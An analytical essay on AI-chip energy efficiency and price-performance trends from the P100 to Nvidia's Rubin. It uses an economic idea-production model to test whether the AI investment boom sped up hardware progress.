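Rated power, or thermal design power, is the heat that a chip's cooling system has to handle, not a measurement of the power the chip draws. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a textbook that puts rated power at about two-thirds of peak draw. Using rated power instead of actual draw affects the growth rate only if the ratio between the two changes from chip to chip.

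### The long-run trend

In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate GPU energy use to work out when regenerating an AI image will be cheaper than storing it. They calculate that the energy per FP16 operation fell by 31% a year, so work per joule rose by 45% a year (1 ÷ 0.69 = 1.45). The table converts all the estimates to work per joule and gives 90% confidence intervals where available.

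| Study | Hardware | Format | Yearly gain in operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Top Nvidia GPU of each year, 2007–2025 | FP16 | 55% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-center GPUs | FP16 | 45% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Same chips | Lowest supported precision | 72% |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–March 2025 | 16-bit | 34% (25–43%) |
| Pilz and colleagues | Same, from July 2021 | 8-bit | 26% (20–32%) |
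| Pilz and colleagues | Same, from 2019 | Best of 32, 16 and 8 bits | 51% (39–63%) |

For Nvidia's top GPUs, performance per watt rose faster than performance per dollar because power ratings grew by 8.6% a year while prices grew by 22.7%. Power ratings rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts for the B300.

Without the one-time tenfold jump from 16-bit circuits and tensor cores, the 55% would be about 37%. That is close to the 34% that Pilz and colleagues measured for AI supercomputers starting in 2019, when the leading machines already had tensor cores.

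### Nvidia's GPUs before and after 2020

In the next table, the 16-bit figures for the P100, A100 and B200 come from Zheng and colleagues. The others are calculated from Nvidia's specifications. Rubin's speeds and 1,800-watt power figure come from Nvidia's preliminary datasheet, where that wattage is an assumption used in performance comparisons. The B200 and B300 are the versions on eight-GPU boards. All speeds are for dense floating-point operations.

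| Chip | Launch | Rated power, watts | Joules per trillion operations, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 300 | 14.14 | – | – |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 2.40 | – | – |
| A100 | mid-2020 | 400 | 1.28 | – | – |
| H100 | late 2022 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.350 | – |
| B200 | late 2024 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| B300 | mid-2025 | 1,100 | 0.49 | 0.244 | 0.079 |
| Rubin | August–October 2026 | 1,800 | 0.45 | 0.103 | 0.051 |

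From the P100 to the A100, 16-bit work per joule rose 11-fold in four years, or 82% a year. From the A100 to the B200, it rose 2.9-fold, or 31% a year if the interval is also four years. Dating the chips by their first volume shipments makes the interval four and a half years and lowers the rate to 27%.

Most of the earlier gain came from tensor cores. The tenfold jump that Del Sozzo and colleagues describe includes a doubling from 16-bit circuits, which the P100 already had, so tensor cores account for a factor of about 5. Without them, efficiency would have risen 2.2-fold between the P100 and the A100, or 22% a year. Figures for the V100, the first chip with tensor cores, support this estimate. It was 5.9 times as efficient as the P100, and efficiency rose 23% a year from the V100 to the A100.

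The apparent slowdown after 2020 is therefore mostly the end of a one-time gain. Ordinary progress at 16 bits was 22–23% a year before the A100, 27% from the A100 to the H100, and 26% from the H100 to the B200. These rates are too similar to suggest an acceleration, and in any case engineers did most of the design work on all of these chips before the boom.

The B200's gain seems to have come from using more silicon. It draws 4.8 watts per billion transistors, compared with 8.8 for the H100, although both chips use versions of the same TSMC process. Nvidia could spread the work over two dies and run each at lower power, which saves energy, but the buyer pays for the second die.

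Rubin, the first architecture designed mainly during the boom, needs about as much energy per 16-bit operation as the B200, even though TSMC claims power savings of up to 30% for the move to its 3-nanometer generation. This may be partly because rated power covers the whole chip, including much faster memory and links. The rating also has to cover the most demanding work. If that is 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, a Rubin GPU doing 16-bit arithmetic may draw less than its rated 1,800 watts, in which case the table overstates its energy per 16-bit operation.

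### Narrower numbers

The results look better for recent chips when each one uses its narrowest floating-point format.

| Step | 16-bit | 8-bit | Narrowest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to A100 | 82% a year | – | 82% a year |
| A100 to H100 | 27% | – | 68% |
| H100 to B200 | 26% | 26% | 78% |
| B200 to Rubin | −1% | 55% | 55% |

Even in the last column, no later step exceeds the 82% from before the boom. But the earlier and later figures both include gains that can't continue. Tensor cores raise the rate before 2020, and the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers raises it afterwards.

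The 8-bit column has neither problem and shows the strongest sign of faster progress in the per-watt data. Work per joule grew by 26% a year from the H100 to the B200 and by 55% a year from the B200 to Rubin. A 30% power saving from the new manufacturing process would explain only a factor of 1.4 of Rubin's 2.2-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for better design. Nvidia's extra research could have produced this kind of improvement.

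Still, this comparison covers only two chips, and Rubin's power rating is uncertain. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a secondary source, lists two power modes, of about 1,800 and 2,300 watts. If Rubin reaches its advertised speeds only in the higher mode, the 8-bit gain falls to 35% a year, and 16-bit arithmetic takes about 30% more energy than on the B200.

### Measured systems

TOP500's Green500 list ranks supercomputers by their measured energy efficiency in solving a large set of equations. The leader in June 2026 was KAIROS, a French machine with Hopper GPUs (TOP500, 2026). It performed 73.28 billion operations per second per watt, which equals 13.6 joules per trillion operations. That is almost 20 times the H100's energy use per operation in the chip table, mainly because the test requires 64-bit precision.

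This measured efficiency has nearly stopped improving. Pilz and colleagues cite data from Benhari and colleagues in which the best result rose 31% a year, from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in 2013 to 65 billion in 2023. At that rate, the leader would have reached about 145 billion by 2026. Instead, KAIROS leads with 73.28 billion, only about 4% a year better than the 2023 record. It had already set that result by the November 2025 list, for which TOP500 (2025) reports the same three leaders. Third place rose only from 69.1 billion in November 2024, according to TOP500 (2024), to 69.43 billion in June 2026.

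However, the stall is weak evidence about AI work. All ten leaders in June 2026 used Nvidia's Hopper GPUs or AMD's MI300A, and none used Blackwell. Nvidia has been reducing 64-bit performance to make room for narrower formats, so its newer chips have less of an advantage in this test. TOP500 (2026) also counted only 27 new systems in its November 2026 list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, the fewest ever. Companies have little reason to stop profitable AI work to run the test.

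MLPerf, a set of benchmarks based on AI programs, would be a better check, but Pilz and colleagues note that it also relies on voluntary submissions and that few owners use it.

Nvidia's own projections for real programs suggest smaller gains than the peak figures do. According to the Rubin datasheet, a Rubin GPU trains large language models up to 6 times as fast as a Hopper GPU at 8-bit precision, while using 1,800 watts instead of 700. That is up to 2.3 times the work per joule, compared with 3.4 times in the chip table. The 2.3-fold gain works out to about 25% a year over the three and three-quarter years between the two launches. For simulations of fluids and oil fields, Rubin is 3 to 4 times as fast, so it does only 1.2 to 1.6 times as much work per joule.

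### From the chip to the data center

A GPU accounts for only part of a data center's electricity use. Pilz and colleagues estimate the rest with this formula:

site power = rated power per chip × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers processors, network switches and storage. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power that reaches its computers, so it reflects the power used for cooling and lost in electrical equipment. Pilz and colleagues put it at 1.22 for AI data centers in 2019 and 1.10 in 2025. Better cooling and power supply therefore added less than 2% a year to overall efficiency, and nearly all the improvement came from the hardware.

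xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 Hopper GPUs, needs about 300 megawatts for 2.0 × 10²⁰ FP16 operations per second. That is 1.5 joules per trillion operations, more than twice the figure for the GPU alone. NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which works out to 2,500 watts per GPU and 0.63 joules per trillion operations. By this comparison, a whole site became 2.4 times as efficient, although the GPU itself improved only 1.6-fold at 16 bits.

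The difference comes from the equipment around the GPU. With the multipliers used for Colossus, each Rubin GPU would need about 4,000 watts of site power, and the site would use 1.0 joule per trillion operations. Some of the saving is probably real. Nvidia cools the whole Rubin rack with water at up to 45°C, so many sites can do without chillers, which use a lot of energy. But Nvidia's figure assumes an ideal site of its own design, while the estimate for Colossus adds up maximum ratings. Measurements from a working Rubin site would be much more reliable.

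### Does scarce power change the incentive?

These trends may give a poor forecast if electricity is becoming the main limit on AI. Pilz and colleagues project that, if growth continues, the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and they expect power to be the main constraint. A company that can't get a larger grid connection can expand only by getting more computation from each watt.

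Limited site power is a much stronger incentive to improve energy efficiency than the electricity bill. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price that Zheng and colleagues assume, running a B200 at its full 1,000 watts for three years costs about $2,100, less than 6% of the chip's estimated $37,000 price. Halving its energy use would save its owner about $1,050. On a site with no spare power, the same improvement could double the number of operations the owner can sell.

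Nvidia expects customers to care about energy efficiency. In its Rubin datasheet, it says that speed and performance per watt determine profitability, and claims up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 on one language model. Peak 4-bit efficiency improved only about 2.2-fold from the B200 to Rubin, so most of the claimed gain must come from faster memory and links, software, and the choice of a workload that suits the new system.

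The timing also supports this objection. If an architecture takes three to four years to design, one that engineers began in 2024 in response to power shortages would not ship until 2027 or 2028. The lack of faster progress at 16 bits so far therefore doesn't rule out a response to the shortages, and Rubin's 8-bit gain may be an early part of one.

But a stronger incentive doesn't guarantee more efficient chips. TSMC's new processes improve energy efficiency by only about 13% a year, so any further gains have to come from chip design. Data-center owners can also fit more computing into a limited power supply without reducing the energy per operation. Rubin racks shift power between processors as demand changes and use capacitors to absorb sudden swings, which lets an owner install more GPUs on the same grid connection. The easiest way to save energy in recent years, using fewer bits per number,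 is nearly exhausted. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, and halving the width again would leave only four.

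## What the episode says about the response to research

Rubin's 8-bit gain may be partly due to Nvidia's extra research, but one chip isn't enough to show how strongly hardware progress responds to research in general. Economists' standard model of that response predicts that the boom raised the annual growth rate of price-performance by between zero and about 20 percentage points, depending on whose research is counted and how soon it takes effect. The data fit nearly all of these predictions equally well.

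### The model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain productivity in the whole economy, and others have since applied it to single technologies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as operations per second per dollar, S is research input, and θ is a constant.

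The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the rate of progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is 0, a researcher adds the same percentage every year, however good the chips already are. If β is 1, a researcher adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

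Suppose now that the technology grows at a steady rate. The right-hand side of the equation must then be constant, so the growth of S^λ has to cancel out the growth of A^β:

λ × growth of S = β × growth of A

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of S = r × growth of S

The returns parameter r is therefore the percentage by which the technology improves in the long run for each one percent rise in research input.

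Unlike steady growth in research, a sudden jump speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose λ is 1, r is 5, and price-performance is growing 40% a year while research input grows 7%. If research input doubles overnight and then goes on growing at 7%, the rate of progress doubles at once, to 96% a year (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). But faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the extra growth falls by half after about six years and by three-quarters after about fourteen, and the rate eventually returns to 40%. Price-performance ends up 32 times (2⁵) what it would have been at that date without the jump.

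If λ is 0.5 and r is still 5, growth jumps only to 61% and the gain takes longer to fade, but the final level is the same. So r determines the long-run effect of an increase in research, while λ largely determines the effect in the first few years.

The boom interests economists because a sudden change in research could in principle let them infer λ as well as r, the ratio of the two exponents. When research and technology both grow smoothly, economists can infer only r from the growth rates.

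### An estimate from Moore's law

The best-known estimate of r for chips comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that maintaining Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain the calculation. They added up research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014 and divided it by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result grew 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, which is 35% a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5, and if λ is 1, β is 0.2. (These are continuously compounded rates. As ordinary annual rates, they are about 41% and 7%.)

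An r of 5 is very high. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4 and a β of 2.4, so r is only about 0.3. Research on chips has become much less productive since 1971, but Bloom and colleagues attribute this to the industry doing so much more of it, not to chips being an unusually difficult field. Of all the cases for which they calculate β, only one series on cotton yields has a lower value than chips.

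The value of r depends heavily on whose research is counted. The table shows 35% divided by several estimates of research growth. The last row uses figures from the blog Nintil, which rechecked the data for companies that make chips or chip-making equipment and left out those that only design chips.

| Research included | Period | Rise in research input | Yearly growth | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
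| Chip and equipment companies, weighted by their share of semiconductor patents | 1971–2014 | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Baseline of Bloom and colleagues | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates | 1971–2014 | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 1971–2014 | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| TSMC and equipment makers | 1995–2015 | 8-fold | 10.5% | 3.3 |

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that research on transistor density grew even less than the lowest of these figures. Companies found many other uses for semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors, and the patent count includes those uses. If only half of the relevant patents concerned transistor density by 2014, the 8-fold rise would become 4-fold, and r would be about 11. They also suggest that the most talented engineers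 left for software, and if the loss of talent was large enough, effective research on chips didn't grow at all.

They offer this as a hypothetical and don't believe that the amount of research stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues reply by asking whether anyone really thinks that the same number of equally good researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. Their objection applies to the extreme version, but not to the milder one in which r is 7 or 11.

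Another caveat is that Bloom and colleagues measured how many transistors fit on a chip, while buyers of AI chips care about price-performance, or operations per dollar. An r of 5 carries over only if price-performance responds to research in the same way as transistor counts. The two grew at broadly similar rates before the boom, so this is a reasonable starting assumption.

### What the model predicts for the boom

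The test starts from growth of 40% a year, which is what an r of 5 implies when research input grows 7% a year, and close to the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips. It asks how fast price-performance should have grown over the next three years if research input sped up and improved products immediately. Solving the equation for a period of T years gives:

(A at the end ÷ A at the start)^β = 1 + β × g × T × m

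Here g is the initial continuously compounded growth rate (0.336 for 40% a year), and m is the average of S^λ over the period, relative to its starting value.

Nvidia's research staff grew about 1.6-fold in the first three years of the boom, or 17% a year. With λ at 1, m is 1.28, and the right-hand side is 1 + 0.2 × 0.336 × 3 × 1.28 = 1.258. Raising that to the fifth power gives a 3.15-fold improvement in three years, or 47% a year. Without the extra research, the improvement would have been 2.74-fold, so after three years the boom would have given buyers only about 15% more performance for their money.

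The next table repeats the calculation for other measures of research. In every case r is 5.

| Research input over three years | Predicted yearly growth, λ = 1 | Predicted yearly growth, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Up 14% (whole chip industry, after an assumed 4% yearly rise in pay) | 38% | 39% |
| Up 22% (the earlier trend) | 40% | 40% |
| Up 60% (Nvidia's research staff) | 47% | 43% |
| Up 150% (Nvidia's research spending) | 61% | 49% |

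If research has no effect on progress, growth stays at 40% a year. Epoch AI puts actual growth between 36% and 66% a year, so every prediction in the table fits, including that one. The bottom-right cell's exact match with Epoch AI's central estimate of 49% is a coincidence. Starting from 33% a year, Epoch AI's estimate for GPUs before the boom, the 60% rise in research with λ at 1 leads to growth of only 39%, which is less than the 40% predicted with the higher starting rate and no effect from research.

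Researchers in this field often fail to detect an effect. Erdil and colleagues say that any serious measure of research input should at least make it possible to reject the hypothesis that λ is zero. They write that in practice, often no measure of input significantly improves the model's fit to the data.

The first row gives the least support to the expectation that the boom would speed up progress. Bloom and colleagues estimated r from the whole industry's research, and by that measure research input grew more slowly after 2021 than it had since 1971, so even a high r predicts no acceleration. The larger predictions come from applying the industry's r to Nvidia alone.

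That combination is inconsistent. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures of research often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. Intel's research grew twice as fast as the industry's, so Intel's implied r was half as large. If Nvidia's r is also 2.6, its 150% rise in research spending implies growth of 53% a year rather than 61%.

Three years of data are also too little to estimate r well. Doubling r from 5 to 10 while keeping λ at 1 would raise the predicted effect of a 60% increase in research only from 47% to 50%. The predictions differ greatly only over decades, as rising difficulty shrinks the initial gain.

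### Adding a delay

The calculation so far assumes that research improves the chips on sale as soon as a company pays for it. But Nvidia seems to need three to four years to develop a new architecture, and TSMC needs longer for a manufacturing process. The next table shows how a delay changes the results for the two larger increases in research, with λ at 1.

| Delay | Research input up 60% | Research input up 150% |
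|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 61% |
| One year | 43% | 49% |
| Two years | 41% | 42% |
| Three years | 40% | 40% |

With a three-year delay, there would be no effect between early 2023 and late 2025, because the chips companies sold then would have come from research done between early 2020 and late 2022, before the boom. Some research, such as the work on the B300's arithmetic units, may reach products sooner, so a small effect would remain.

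Two other details make even that small effect harder to detect. Nvidia's research spending rose by only 18% in the first year of the boom and by more than 40% in each of the next two, so the steady growth in the table places too much of the increase in the early part of the boom. Epoch AI's series also records chips when companies sell them, which can be a year or more after the chips become available.

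Acceleration would therefore be more likely to show up between 2026 and 2029. The series would have to be about twice as long to tell 47% from 40% with any confidence, even if errors in different quarters were unrelated. They are closely related, because a single change of hardware generation affects a year or more of sales. The comparison would also require a more precise estimate of growth before the boom, which data from after 2022 can't provide.

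### Errors that could raise or lower the result

The predicted effect is about seven percentage points a year if research input grew 60% and there was no delay. Several measurement errors are at least as large.

Some factors would make research look more effective than it was. Counting the GB300's 4-bit speed adds about nine percentage points to the measured growth rate, and assuming that the H100's price fell adds about seven. A smaller markup on Blackwell than on Hopper may also have raised the measured rate.

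Higher profit margins and shortages would instead hide a real effect. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that applies Jones's equation to hardware, assumes that the cost of each additional unit of computing rises steeply when the whole world tries to buy more at once. A spending boom can then raise both research and prices, and the higher prices can cancel out the benefit of the research for years.

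Research spending is also an imperfect measure of research. Nvidia's research input grew between 1.6-fold and 2.5-fold, depending on how much of the increase in spending per employee paid for better work. Bloom and colleagues would divide spending by a general wage for skilled workers, reasoning that less talented researchers earn less and so count for less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay tracks talent closely enough for this to work. They cite Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers. As a Hewlett-Packard engineer in 1976, he earned about $25,000, only 22% more than the average male college graduate.

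Nvidia's totals also include research on software and AI models. If hardware research grew more slowly than the total, the test's predicted acceleration is too high, and finding no acceleration would make the estimate of r too low.

Even if λ can eventually be estimated from the boom, the estimate may be too low for predicting what a gradual increase in research would achieve, because the boom was a rapid expansion. Bloom and colleagues expect λ to be lower in the short run than in the long run, since a company that tries to double its research within a year will duplicate work and run out of talented people to hire.

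### A slowdown that didn't happen

All of these calculations assume that price-performance would have kept growing at 40% a year without the boom, but growth might have slowed. Kressel, in a chapter published by the OECD, writes that the historical pace of progress in transistor density is coming to an end, and Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* discusses how that would affect AI.

The model's β already allows for improvements becoming gradually harder to find. But if chips are approaching a physical limit, the difficulty rises faster than a constant β implies. Suppose growth would have fallen to 30% a year without the boom. A 60% rise in research input would then have produced growth of 36%. Growth would still have been lower than the earlier 40%, even though the extra research added six percentage points.

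The argument that AI investment prevented a slowdown is easy to abuse, because people can explain away any disappointing result by assuming that progress would otherwise have been slower. It needs evidence from before 2022, such as company roadmaps with later dates or forecasts of slower progress. TSMC's N2 process arrived on the schedule the company had set before the boom, so in that case at least, there was no slowdown for AI investment to prevent.

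### No untreated chips

The boom only partly resembles a natural experiment, which is an event that changes conditions for one group and leaves a similar group alone, as a deliberate experiment would. ChatGPT's release surprised the chip industry, so the timing of the boom had little to do with the state of chip research. But the boom left no similar group of chips unaffected.

With such a group, the calculation would be simple:

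effect = change in growth of AI chips − change in growth of comparison chips

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as inflation, a slower manufacturing roadmap or a new subsidy. It works only if both groups would have followed the same path without the boom.

Consumer GPUs seem the natural comparison group because they do similar arithmetic to AI chips and have published prices, but the boom could have affected them too. Nvidia designs both kinds of chip, and much of its research serves both. If consumer GPUs improved as fast as AI chips after 2022, the extra research could have achieved nothing, or it could have improved both. Consumer GPUs also compete with AI chips for memory, factory capacity and engineers. If growth in AI chips' price-performance rose from 40% to 49%, while growth for consumer GPUs fell from 33% to 25% because memory became expensive,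 the formula would give an effect of 17 points, but 8 of them would come from the slowdown in consumer GPUs.

The two groups may also have been improving at different rates before the boom, since Epoch AI measured faster progress for GPUs used in machine learning than for the top GPUs of all kinds.

Central processors (CPUs) are further removed from AI, but AMD and Nvidia sell both CPUs and AI chips, and TSMC makes many of both. CPU progress also depends heavily on how well AMD and Intel do. Nintil reports that AMD's processors became about six times as fast on one benchmark between 2016 and 2020, while Intel's improved only 1.5-fold. AMD's research spending had been flat in the years for which Nintil had data, while Intel's was by far the largest in the industry. Since CPU progress can change this much without a change in research spending, using CPUs as the comparison group could easily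 hide an effect of seven points or create a false one.

Simple chips for cars and appliances would avoid most of this overlap. But they use old manufacturing processes and compete on reliability and cost more than on speed, so there is little reason to think AI chips would have followed the same path without the boom. The chips most similar to AI chips were also the most affected by the boom.

Another option is to compare companies. Nvidia's research grew much faster than the industry's, so if research improves chips quickly, Nvidia's chips should have improved faster than those of competitors whose research grew less. But there are only a handful of companies to compare, and they learn from each other's designs and buy from the same suppliers. Their research budgets also depend on past success, since a company with a better chip earns more to spend on the next one, so Nvidia could lead in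 both research and performance even if this year's research didn't cause this year's performance.

### Could better chips speed up their own development?

Some forecasts of AI progress depend on hardware continuing to respond strongly to research. An Open Philanthropy model of how fast AI might advance simulates hardware research alongside software research and spending. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems did the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips would let more AI systems run, those systems would do more research, and the research would produce still better chips.

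Whether this loop speeds up over time depends on r. If research input rises in proportion to performance per dollar, A can replace S in the equation:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research input has historically led to about five doublings of performance per dollar, well above the threshold of 1. It gives this loop about a 65% chance of accelerating on its own, not counting obstacles such as regulation.

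The probability isn't higher because the historical figure covers all research inputs, and AI systems would at first supply only the thinking. Chip research also needs laboratories, test wafers and expensive machines. If we simply assume that thinking accounts for a fixed share of what research achieves, the loop requires that share multiplied by r to exceed 1. The share therefore has to be more than a fifth if r is 5, and almost two-fifths if r is 2.6, the value for Intel alone.

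Room for improvement could also run out. Forethought thinks chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold before reaching a physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. At 40% a year, a hundredfold improvement would take about 14 years, so r may not stay at its 1971–2014 value for long, even without help from AI.

The boom provides almost no evidence for or against the high r in this argument, but its delays are relevant. Forethought expects new technology to take months to reach chip factories and many more months to reach customers in quantity, though it says factories can often start printing a new design without delay. Chips designed by people have taken much longer from start to finish. Forethought could fairly reply that much of that time goes into design work, which AI systems might do far faster. But AI systems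 would have more trouble shortening the time it takes to process a wafer, build a machine or find out why a new process has too many defects. So the loop could have a high r and still start slowly.

### What happens if spending stops growing

The model also implies that progress slows if research input stops growing, because, as Bloom and colleagues note, input has to keep growing just to keep progress steady. AI companies can't increase their spending on chips at the present rate forever. If chip companies' revenue levels off, their research budgets may level off too, and one might conclude that hardware progress would almost stop.

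The equation predicts a milder slowdown. If research input stayed constant, with λ at 1 and r at 5, growth in price-performance would fall from 40% a year to 29% after five years, 22% after ten and 15% after twenty. With λ at 0.5, it would still be 29% after ten years. The same number of researchers would keep making improvements, but each would take more work. If research input instead grew 3% a year, progress would eventually settle at about 16% a year.

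Even this may be too pessimistic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a different equation, in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers and improvements don't become harder to find. A constant number of researchers would then keep progress steady indefinitely, and an 18-fold increase from a few thousand researchers would have raised the growth rate by only about a third. Moore's law shows no clear sign of such a rise, but it would be easy to miss if it happened gradually over four decades.

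Research spending also doesn't have to fall as far as revenue. The share of revenue that Nvidia spends on research has fallen by about two-thirds since fiscal 2023, so the company could lose two-thirds of its revenue and keep its whole research budget without spending a larger share on research than it did then. But it might still cut research. Intel cut its research spending by 17% in 2025, when its chip sales fell by only 4%. With λ at 1, and ignoring any delay, a cut of that size across the industry would lower growth from 40% to about 32% a year.

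There is little sign yet that spending on AI chips is leveling off. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which was slower than in 2023. If a dollar buys 40–50% more computing each year, spending on these chips is still rising by about 70–80% a year.

When spending levels off, the delay between research and new chips will at first benefit buyers. Chips based on the large research budgets of 2025 and 2026 would continue to arrive until about 2030, and weaker demand could force sellers to cut their margins. Price-performance might therefore grow unusually fast in the first years of a slump, before slower research growth holds it back.
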